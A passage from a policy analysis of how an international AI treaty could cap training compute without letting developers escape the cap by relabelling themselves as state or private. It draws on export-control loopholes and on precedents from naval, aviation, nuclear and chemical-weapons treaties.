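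The most useful records are often private. A share register would show the fund's 51% stake but not the buy-out option, and a public contract might not specify who keeps the weights. Transfers of weights are even harder to detect. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that AI models almost always cross borders electronically, so export authorities have to rely on methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics.

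### When relabelling pays

A simple model shows how strong the incentive could be. Let V be the value of the forbidden run, C the cost of conversion, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Relabelling pays if V > C + p × F. With invented numbers:

- Value of the run: $10 billion.
- Cost of conversion: $200 million.
- Chance of detection: 30%.
- Penalty: $1 billion.
- Expected cost: $0.2 billion + 30% of $1 billion = $0.5 billion.

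The run is worth 20 times the expected cost of relabelling it. Even certain detection would raise that cost to only $1.2 billion. With a 30% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $33 billion to deter the developer. The $1 billion penalty would deter a developer from relabelling a run worth $300 million, so modest fines would stop small developers but not the large ones, which were the treaty's main target.

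This calculation assumes that the developer keeps the model after paying the fine. If inspectors can stop the run and delete the weights before anyone uses them, relabelling is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × V > C + p × F. Stopping the run therefore deters far more than a fine of this size, but with the same numbers, the chance of detection would still have to exceed 89% to make relabelling not worthwhile.

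Governments do not value military advantage in dollars, and nobody can measure p in advance. A government might also fear the treaty's collapse, which could be a much larger penalty than any fine. But a government that sponsors the relabelling is unlikely to punish its own partner, so the deterrent would have to come from abroad. If the arrangement complies with the treaty's wording, there is no violation to punish, so F is zero and relabelling is worthwhile whenever the value of the run exceeds the cost of conversion.

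### The 50% affiliates rule

US export controls show how easy it can be to avoid a restriction by using a different legal entity. The Commerce Department's Entity List used to cover a listed organisation and its branches, but not its legally distinct subsidiaries unless Commerce listed them too. A listed company could therefore try to buy restricted goods through a new subsidiary. In the Federal Register (2025), Commerce said it had repeatedly published new rules to add such affiliates, but it did not estimate how many companies had been created for evasion.

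In September 2025, Commerce extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations directly or indirectly own at least 50%. Their stakes are added together, so one organisation with 35% and another with 15% are enough. If listed organisations own half of one company, and that company owns half of a second, the second is also restricted, even though their indirect stake in it is only 25%.

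The rule depends on ownership, so a listed company could keep a 49% stake and control the board without automatically triggering it. Commerce treats such ties as a warning sign. An exporter who knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception that applies.

Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* estimates that the rule increased the number of restricted organisations from the thousands to well into the tens of thousands. Yet Commerce expected its main changes to the Entity List to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year. Perhaps most of the newly restricted affiliates buy nothing that needs a licence, or Commerce underestimated the number of applications.

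There was little time to find out, because the rule was in force only from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce agency responsible, then suspended it for a year. The United States had agreed to this in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In November 2026, the bureau extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless the bureau acts again. Two rivals could similarly trade away enforcement of a treaty's rule against relabelling.

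As with the Pentagon's list, the analogy fails in one important way, because companies have reason to hide a connection that gets them restricted but would advertise one that exempted them from a cap.

### Military end users and the sale of Honor

Commerce has a separate rule for exports to "military end users" in China and some other countries. It lists some of these organisations, but exporters must also check whether unlisted customers meet the definition. The rule can therefore cover a new company from its first day if the company works for the armed forces. The affiliates rule would also cover subsidiaries of listed military end users, but a subsidiary whose military owners are all unlisted would be covered only if it met the definition itself.

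This combination of a list and a definition works for export controls partly because an exporter can turn down a doubtful customer. Treaty inspectors would need a definite answer, and the other government would have to accept it.

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company on the US Entity List since 2019, freed part of its business from export restrictions by selling it. In November 2020 it sold its phone brand Honor to a new company set up by more than 30 dealers and agents, with backing from state-owned investors in Shenzhen. Huawei attributed the sale to its difficulty in obtaining parts, and said it kept no shares in Honor and would have no role in managing it. By early 2021, Honor had agreements with American suppliers again, including Intel and Qualcomm.

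Some Republican members of Congress asked Commerce to list Honor as well, and the departments that decide on listings reportedly split evenly. The 50% rule would not have settled the matter, because Huawei no longer owned any shares in Honor.

Honor is a useful precedent because much the same staff and products escaped a restriction within months. But Huawei had to give up a whole business and its future profits. A developer that transferred a training run to a state company could keep a copy of the weights, so it would lose much less.

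### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies' use of rented chips is good evidence of how the foreign-partner route can work. In October 2023, Commerce barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia then grew to serve Chinese customers. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, a US senator has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips overseas.

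Commerce closed most of this gap on 19 November 2026. Its new rule takes into account the ultimate parent of a data centre's customer, covers access through intermediaries and adds up the capacity of linked sites (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A data centre that later begins serving restricted customers needs a licence at that point. The rule also covers computing used to train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

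The licence requirement starts above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes), or about 760 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose in about 38 days. A treaty with a cap that low would need a much lower licensing threshold.

The US Commerce Department claims that the 2023 rule already covered rented computing. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the department's earlier advice that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. The US government took three years to correct the wording, even though it could act alone. Under a treaty, the governments that benefited from such a gap would have to agree to close it.

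The same rule removed a US export control on the weights of advanced models, a control Commerce had already said it would not enforce (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The United States therefore tightened access to chips while dropping a control on the transfer of finished weights, although restrictions on military and weapons uses may still apply.

Detection can also take much longer than a typical training run. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, in 2024. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Commerce blacklisted the company in November 2026, while its ownership and possible chip smuggling were still under investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

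### Four repairs and what they would catch

Aggregating affiliates means adding up the holdings of related owners and the computation of related developers. If companies are exempt, this would largely stop governments from using special-purpose entities to gain the exemption, since three state funds with 20% each would count as one owner with 60%. It would also deny the exemption to a start-up in which public pension funds had invested independently. But if state developers are exempt, the same calculation would exempt the company that the three funds invested in. A better principle for that case, also in the affiliates rule, is that the strictest restriction applies when owners face different ones. A treaty could apply the cap whenever any body that decides on, pays for or carries out a run is subject to it. A ministry would then lose its exemption if it hired a company, even for genuine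 defence work.

Looking through to the beneficiary means asking who will receive or use the model. Commerce did this in May 2025, when it called training models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in China a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). This repair could close the contract, weight-transfer and foreign-partner routes, but a general-purpose model may have millions of beneficiaries. A public institute that released its weights under an exemption for state developers would have private beneficiaries everywhere, and if companies were exempt instead, any that sold to a ministry would have a state beneficiary. Drafters could count only those who get exclusive or early access, but enforcing that limit would require finding the private agreements that grant it. Even checking ownership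 takes a lot of work. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters could not comply with the rule without tracing foreign customers' ownership to the ultimate owners.

An anti-avoidance clause would deny the exemption if obtaining it was a main purpose of the arrangement. Many tax treaties contain a similar clause. It could cover all five routes, including versions the drafters did not foresee, and would make relabelling a violation even if the paperwork was correct. But purpose alone is a poor test. Huawei sold Honor because of the restrictions, yet the sale may have been genuine. The clause should therefore deny the exemption only if the same people also still do most of the work or receive most of the benefit. It could still deny the exemption to a government that nationalised a developer for security reasons and welcomed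 the exemption too. Rival governments would also have to judge each other's motives, whereas a tax authority's decision can be challenged in court.

A waiting period would delay the effect of any change in status. It would work well against a state fund that buys shares just before a run, but it would not affect a contract with a ministry that was already exempt. If the $10 billion run lost half its value in a year, a one-year wait would cost the developer $5 billion, and relabelling would still pay, though the other side would at least gain a year. The wait would also delay honest changes. Under an exemption for companies, researchers who left a public university to found a company, as Zhipu's founders did, would have to wait before it qualified.

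None of these repairs reliably stops unrelated developers from splitting a model's training between them. To catch that, inspectors would still have to add up all the computation used to train the model. If a treaty exempted state developers and adopted every repair in its strictest form, the exemption would cover little more than a ministry that trained a model with its own staff, money and chips and shared it with no company, and few governments could train a frontier model that way.

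## How older treaties drew the line, and the drafting options for AI

Treaties on ships, aircraft, nuclear material and chemicals have all had to separate state from private activity, or military from civilian. Some of these distinctions have worked for decades without the elaborate fixes that an exemption for AI developers would need. They worked best where an inspector could see the thing being classified.

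### Warships and fishing boats

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives warships immunity from other states' jurisdiction. Article 29 defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries external marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer whose name is on an official service list, and has a crew under military discipline. It does not have to carry weapons, as Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity* points out.

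Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982), state ownership alone does not give a ship special treatment. A government ship on commercial business follows the same rules in foreign territorial waters as a merchant ship. Article 236 exempts warships and naval auxiliaries from the convention's rules on marine pollution, but it exempts other state vessels only while they are on non-commercial government service. Governments must still ensure that their exempt ships follow the rules as far as is reasonable and practicable.

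The definition of a warship has worked well because a navy usually wants others to recognise its ships. Submarines are an exception, so Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires them to surface and show their flag in foreign territorial waters. An AI treaty could similarly require a developer to identify itself before using an exemption.

China's maritime militia exploits the other side of the line, using ostensibly civilian fishing boats to help the navy and coast guard press China's claims to disputed waters. Song-Pehamberger and Klein (2026), in *China's maritime hybrid warfare*, describe subsidised boats whose crews include both fishermen and military veterans. None of these boats meets the definition of a warship, and other governments find it hard to respond to them as an armed force. In wartime, the law protects coastal fishing boats from attack unless they are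 part of the enemy's naval effort. Kraska and Monti (2015), in *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia*, think an opponent may find it virtually impossible to tell which boats are part of that effort.

Nobody outside China knows how large the militia is. Kraska and Monti put nearly 200,000 boats in it, whereas Song-Pehamberger and Klein think the number is probably in the thousands. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of a Washington think tank, counted a daily average of 241 militia vessels in disputed waters in 2025. AMTI's *All Together Now* explains that the count included only ships between 45 and 65 metres long, because other vessels in the area are rarely that size. Length is a sensible way to estimate activity, but it could not settle a boat's legal status. In December 2025, about 2,000 Chinese boats formed two lines, each 290 miles long, in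 the East China Sea. *People's War at Sea* (2026), from the Japanese research institute RIPS, says that some of the boats had taken part in militia activities before, but that the newspaper that reported the formation did not claim all of them belonged to the militia.

China's coast guard is closer to relabelling. The navy transferred more than 20 small warships to it, and their missile launchers were removed in the refit. The coast guard has been under the same military command as the navy since 2018, though Beijing still calls it a civilian agency. The ships are still government vessels with immunity, so the change matters less in law than in a crisis, when ramming by a coast guard ship looks less like an act of war than ramming by a navy ship.

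The militia example is a warning mainly for a treaty that exempts private developers, because a government then gains by making its own work look private. If the treaty exempted state developers instead, a government might claim private developers' work as its own.

### Aircraft and the test of use

After the First World War, the Allies banned Germany from having military aircraft and needed a way to tell them from civil aircraft. Their expert commission reported that the task was impossible. The Allied leaders insisted, and in 1922 the commission produced nine technical rules. A single-seat plane with an engine above 60 horsepower counted as military, for example, as did any plane faster than 170 kilometres an hour. Civil aircraft soon passed these limits, and governments abandoned the rules. A cap on training compute could also become outdated as developers learn to train more capable models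 with fewer operations.

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, instead classifies aircraft by how they are used. Article 3 excludes state aircraft and counts aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. The same plane can therefore change status from one day to the next. The chairman of the committee that drafted the article later wrote that the wording was deliberately vague because earlier attempts at precise definitions had failed.

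ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), by the staff of the UN's civil aviation agency, lists 11 facts that can help classify a flight as civil or state, including the owner, the crew, the cargo and any secrecy. It gives none of them fixed weight and concludes that no "magic formula" exists. Governments have disagreed about particular flights. In 1985, US fighters forced an Egyptian airliner to land in Sicily because it was carrying people whom the United States linked to a cruise ship hijacking. The pilot thought he was flying a civil charter, but the United States argued that the mission's purpose, secrecy and armed guards made the plane a state aircraft. A few months later, Israel made a similar argument after intercepting a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials, but ICAO's council condemned the interception as an act against civil aviation.

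Secret transfers of terrorism suspects after September 2001 were a harder case for the test. US agencies reportedly moved the suspects on executive jets without airline markings, one of which changed its registration number several times. Some of the jets ostensibly came from a private company in Massachusetts. In *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law*, Milde (2008), a former head of the aviation agency's legal bureau, notes that the jets' design, markings, ownership and crews were all typical of civil aircraft. He still classifies them as state aircraft because of what they were doing. State aircraft need special permission to enter another country, so on this view the flights broke the Chicago Convention unless the countries concerned had agreed to them.

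The use test therefore gave a sensible legal answer, but only after investigators had worked out what the planes were for. An official at the airport would have seen a private jet and a flight plan that misdescribed the trip. But an aircraft has to land somewhere, and the local authorities may then search it and check the passengers' documents, whereas foreign officials have no such opportunity with a training run.

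Vague wording is also hard to fix once governments have signed. In 1993, a new amendment to the Chicago Convention needed at least 121 ratifications. An amendment adopted in 1984 to prohibit the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight still had 70 of the 102 it needed.

### Nuclear reactors and nuclear material

India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, chose facility by facility which parts of its nuclear program to open to international inspection. Under a separation plan it announced in 2006 as part of a deal with the United States, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, under inspection by 2014. The plan excluded the other eight, as well as India's fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium. The same state-owned company runs both inspected and excluded power reactors, so a test based on ownership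 could not have distinguished them.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) know exactly which Indian reactors they may visit, and a reactor cannot move. But the list leaves out future reactors, and India alone decides whether those are civilian. Critics of the deal also argued that importing uranium for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. A government can make the same kind of substitution with chips, by renting commercial ones for its office work and keeping more of its own for secret training.

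India's plan also covered a plant that would handle both inspected and uninspected fuel. Inspectors would be there while the plant was processing inspected fuel. This resembles the division of the Lux supercomputer by hours, but fuel is easier to track than a model's weights.

Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must put all their peaceful nuclear material under inspection. The treaty forbids them to build nuclear explosives but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear material, such as powering a submarine. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement therefore lets a country withdraw material from inspection for such a use. The country must first tell the IAEA, promise not to use the material for explosives and agree on reporting arrangements. It must keep the agency informed of the material's total amount and composition, and inspection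 resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA does not receive classified knowledge of the military work or have the power to approve it.

The paragraph puts the burden on the government that wants the exemption, but it has hardly been tested. Brazil and Australia both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines and have opened talks with the IAEA about special arrangements for the fuel. The danger is that a country could take out highly enriched uranium for a submarine and then use it to build a bomb while inspectors were kept away.

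Neither approach helps if a government hides a site altogether. Iran's secret nuclear work became public in 2002 because an exiled opposition group exposed it (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

### Chemicals and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no exemption for military owners and applies the same ban to an army, a university and a fertiliser company. It allows some purposes, including research on protection against chemical weapons, but a country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for these purposes.

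A member of the convention can ask for a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Wasil and colleagues report that inspectors can begin within 12 hours of giving notice and that the host cannot refuse. The host may protect its secrets through managed access, which lets it cover equipment, switch off computer screens, remove documents and have inspectors choose a random sample of rooms. If it keeps inspectors out of part of the site, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing there breaks the convention.

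This system has let governments protect military secrets without declaring whole armies off limits, and members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. But no government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have little experience with the most intrusive form of managed access. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. That was a failure of compliance, since nobody doubted that the ban covered Syria's army.

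A treaty that covers every owner is of little use if nobody can check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention covers every owner but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly through an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer, until defectors exposed it.

### What made a line checkable

The older treaty distinctions that worked best had some combination of visible marks, listed sites, few objects and slow change. The table compares the precedents with three things an AI treaty could classify.

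| What the treaty sorts | Visible marks | Listed sites or objects | Few to check | Slow to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Yes | Partly, through lists of officers | Yes | Yes |
| Militia boats | No | No | No | No |
| Aircraft, by use | Yes, but they do not settle the matter | No | No | No, the answer can change with each flight |
| India's power reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical plants | Partly | Yes, if declared | No | Fairly |
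| AI data centres | Partly, through size and power use | Possible | Yes, for the largest | Fairly |
| AI training runs | No | Only through the site | Yes, under a high cap | No |
| The legal status of AI developers | No | Possible | Yes, at the frontier | No |

AI training itself has few of these features, but large data centres have most of them. Only a few organisations train frontier models, so a treaty could list them all. Their legal status would be harder to check, because it can change in a day and leaves no mark on the chips or the weights, which makes a developer more like a militia boat than a warship.

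Data centres may also become harder to check. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers can split a training run among many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They also assume algorithms may improve rapidly, so that the same amount of computation produces a much more capable model. If both happen, a list of large buildings will miss more of the important training, and a cap will need revising often. The Chicago Convention's record suggests that a technical body should be able to lower the cap without waiting for new ratifications.

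These precedents suggest four ways to write an AI treaty. Three of them limit training, and the last leaves training alone.

### Cover every developer, with managed access

The treaty could apply the same cap to armies, companies and institutes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its ban. Inspectors would count chips, measure power and check the size of training runs, while a defence ministry could keep its data, its code and the purpose of its models secret. Drafters would not need to define a state developer. A share sale, a contract, an emergency order or a new label for the developer would not change whether a training run was legal.

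The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website also suggests interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted topics and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, while keeping as many secrets as possible out of the inspectors' reports. Auditors could notice work that power meters would miss, but a weapons laboratory would probably find a resident foreign auditor harder to accept than a meter.

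Many people doubt that great powers would sign such a treaty without some exemption for their armed forces, and history gives them good reason. According to Milde, states have been openly hostile to international rules for their military aircraft since aviation began. In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed standards on how fighters should intercept airliners, even though the standards were meant to protect passengers and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three years earlier. India kept eight reactors out of its deal, and both European AI texts leave out defence. A treaty with an exemption might restrain most of the world's training, whereas a stricter one would restrain very little of what matters if the United States and China refused to join.

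Arms control treaties have not always exempted military work from inspection. Under the first START treaty, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors stay at certain missile plants around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. They agreed to this because each wanted to see inside the other's plants more than it wanted to hide its own. A treaty that exempts one side's armed forces also exempts its rival's, so a government that fears its rival's secret AI training has a reason to give up its own exemption. Wasil and colleagues expect that how much transparency governments accept will depend on how dangerous those governments think AI is.

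This seems right, and it means the objection is about timing. Governments that see advanced AI mainly as a military advantage will demand an exemption, but they might drop the demand if they came to fear losing control of the technology, perhaps after a serious accident. But access can also end, as it did under START's successor treaty. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later.

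There is also the technical objection that privacy-preserving checks on data centres are not ready, so a ministry that signed today would have to accept more intrusive inspections or shut down its larger machines.

### Exempt listed facilities

Following India's example, each government could list a few sites where inspectors may not go. The cap would apply everywhere else, no matter who was training the model. Inspectors could check an address far more easily than they could trace a chain of shareholders, and defence ministries could do secret work at the listed sites. The list would also limit relabelling, because a company could not gain the exemption by changing its owners while its chips stayed in an ordinary data centre.

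Without a further limit, a government could build a huge data centre at a listed site, train anything it wanted there and invite its leading companies in. Drafters could cap the size of the exempt sites, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention caps the quantity of dangerous chemicals. Inspectors would have to count the chips at each site, then make sure no more came in. The exemption would be fairly safe if all the sites in one country were together too small to exceed the treaty's training limit within a year or so.

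That would satisfy a ministry that wanted to adapt finished models to classified data, since such runs are usually small, but not one that wanted to train its own frontier model in secret. A low cap, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would also limit the exempt sites to a small cluster of chips.

A listed site would also make it easy to split a model's training between the site and elsewhere, since weights can enter and leave through a cable or on a disk. Inspectors could add up the computation used to train the model only if they checked what crossed the site's boundary.

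### Require a declaration for each large run

Under this option, the treaty would presume that every large training run is subject to the cap. A government could claim an exemption for a run by declaring it before it began, much as paragraph 14 requires a country to notify the IAEA before it withdraws nuclear material. The declaration would give the site, the planned computation, the computation already used to train any starting weights, and the state body taking responsibility for the run. It would not have to reveal the data or the military purpose.

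Under the presumption, the cap applies in doubtful cases. If nobody has declared a run, inspectors do not need to know whether the developer is a state body, and a government cannot make an illegal run legal by claiming it afterwards. A government that claimed a run would also be on record as responsible for it, so it could not later blame a contractor. Drafters could add an annual quota of exempt computation to stop a government from declaring every frontier run in the country.

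Defence ministries would object that even a bare declaration reveals to rivals how much they are training, when and where. This is a real drawback, although intelligence agencies may already know about the largest sites. A government could also declare a commercial project as military, and inspectors would have no way to check. It could exempt any project this way unless there were a quota, in which case a false declaration would at least use up computation that the ministry might want.

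The Soviet biological programme shows the risk of relying on what governments report. A presumption makes an undeclared run plainly illegal once inspectors find it, but they would still have to search for it, as they would under the first two options.

### Regulate use after training

The treaty could leave training alone and restrict how people use finished models. A finished model has a use to examine, as an aircraft has a mission, so the parties could ban particular uses, such as cyberattacks on power grids, and exempt some military uses without asking who trained the model. The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way for AI systems. Governments would find such a treaty much easier to sign because nobody would inspect their training.

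This is probably the best option for people who worry about misuse in a particular setting, such as policing or hospitals. It is much weaker against dangers that arise before anyone deploys a model. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, and a model that its developer cannot control may do harm inside the laboratory.

Rules on military use are also hard to verify. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as only very slightly verifiable today, and expect verification to remain limited even after five years of serious effort. They are much more optimistic about verifying rules on computation in data centres. A treaty that regulated military use instead of computation would therefore be harder to verify, while one that exempted military use would not cover the models that rivals fear most.

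### Five developers under the four options

The table assumes that the first three options cap training, that the second lists only government sites, and that the third lets a government claim an exemption before a run starts.

| Developer | Every developer covered | Listed facilities exempt | Declaration for each run | Use regulated after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Capped | Capped, unless it trains at a listed site | Capped, unless Beijing claims the run in advance | Training free; rules apply to each use |
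| Contractor-run laboratory | Capped, with its secrets protected | Exempt if its site is on the list | Exempt only for runs that Washington claims | Training free; weapons work probably exempt |
| AGI project under a prime contractor | Capped | Exempt at government sites, capped in the company's own data centres | Exempt for claimed runs, capped for commercial ones | Training free, whatever its size |
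| Public institute | Capped | Capped, unless it shares a listed site | Capped, since its government has little reason to claim the run | Training free; open weights make uses hard to trace |
| Firm under emergency orders | Capped before and after the order | Capped while it stays in its own data centre | Capped, because the order came after the start | Training free; the ministry's use may be exempt |

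The first three options would settle DeepSeek's status, which the authority test from trade law left open to dispute, without anyone having to study its investors' votes or its party committee. Beijing could still exempt DeepSeek's next model by claiming the training run as its own, but it would have to do so openly and use up part of any quota.

Listing facilities works best for contractor-run laboratories. Their classified machines are on government land, and a list avoids the need to decide whether the contractor is part of the state. But drafters would have to list particular machines or buildings and keep commercial work, such as the paid half of Lux, out of them.

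The prime contractor is a harder case under every option except the first. Its staff and code would move between an exempt government training run and a capped commercial one, and its weights might too. Inspectors could classify each run by its site or declaration, but they could not stop researchers from applying what they learned in one run to the other.

A public institute such as the Swiss group behind Apertus has the fewest secrets to protect, so managed access would be a small burden. A low cap could still harm its work a great deal, and its government might then claim an exemption for a model whose weights anyone can download. Drafters who wanted to protect public research would do better to raise the cap for everyone or to approve particular projects openly.

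For the firm under emergency orders, the second and third options work only if further training on existing weights counts as part of the same run. Otherwise its government could move the half-trained model to a listed site or declare the remaining training a new run. The rule is also needed if the treaty covers every developer, to stop a firm from splitting one large run into several small ones, but in that case the emergency order would not affect whether the firm is covered.
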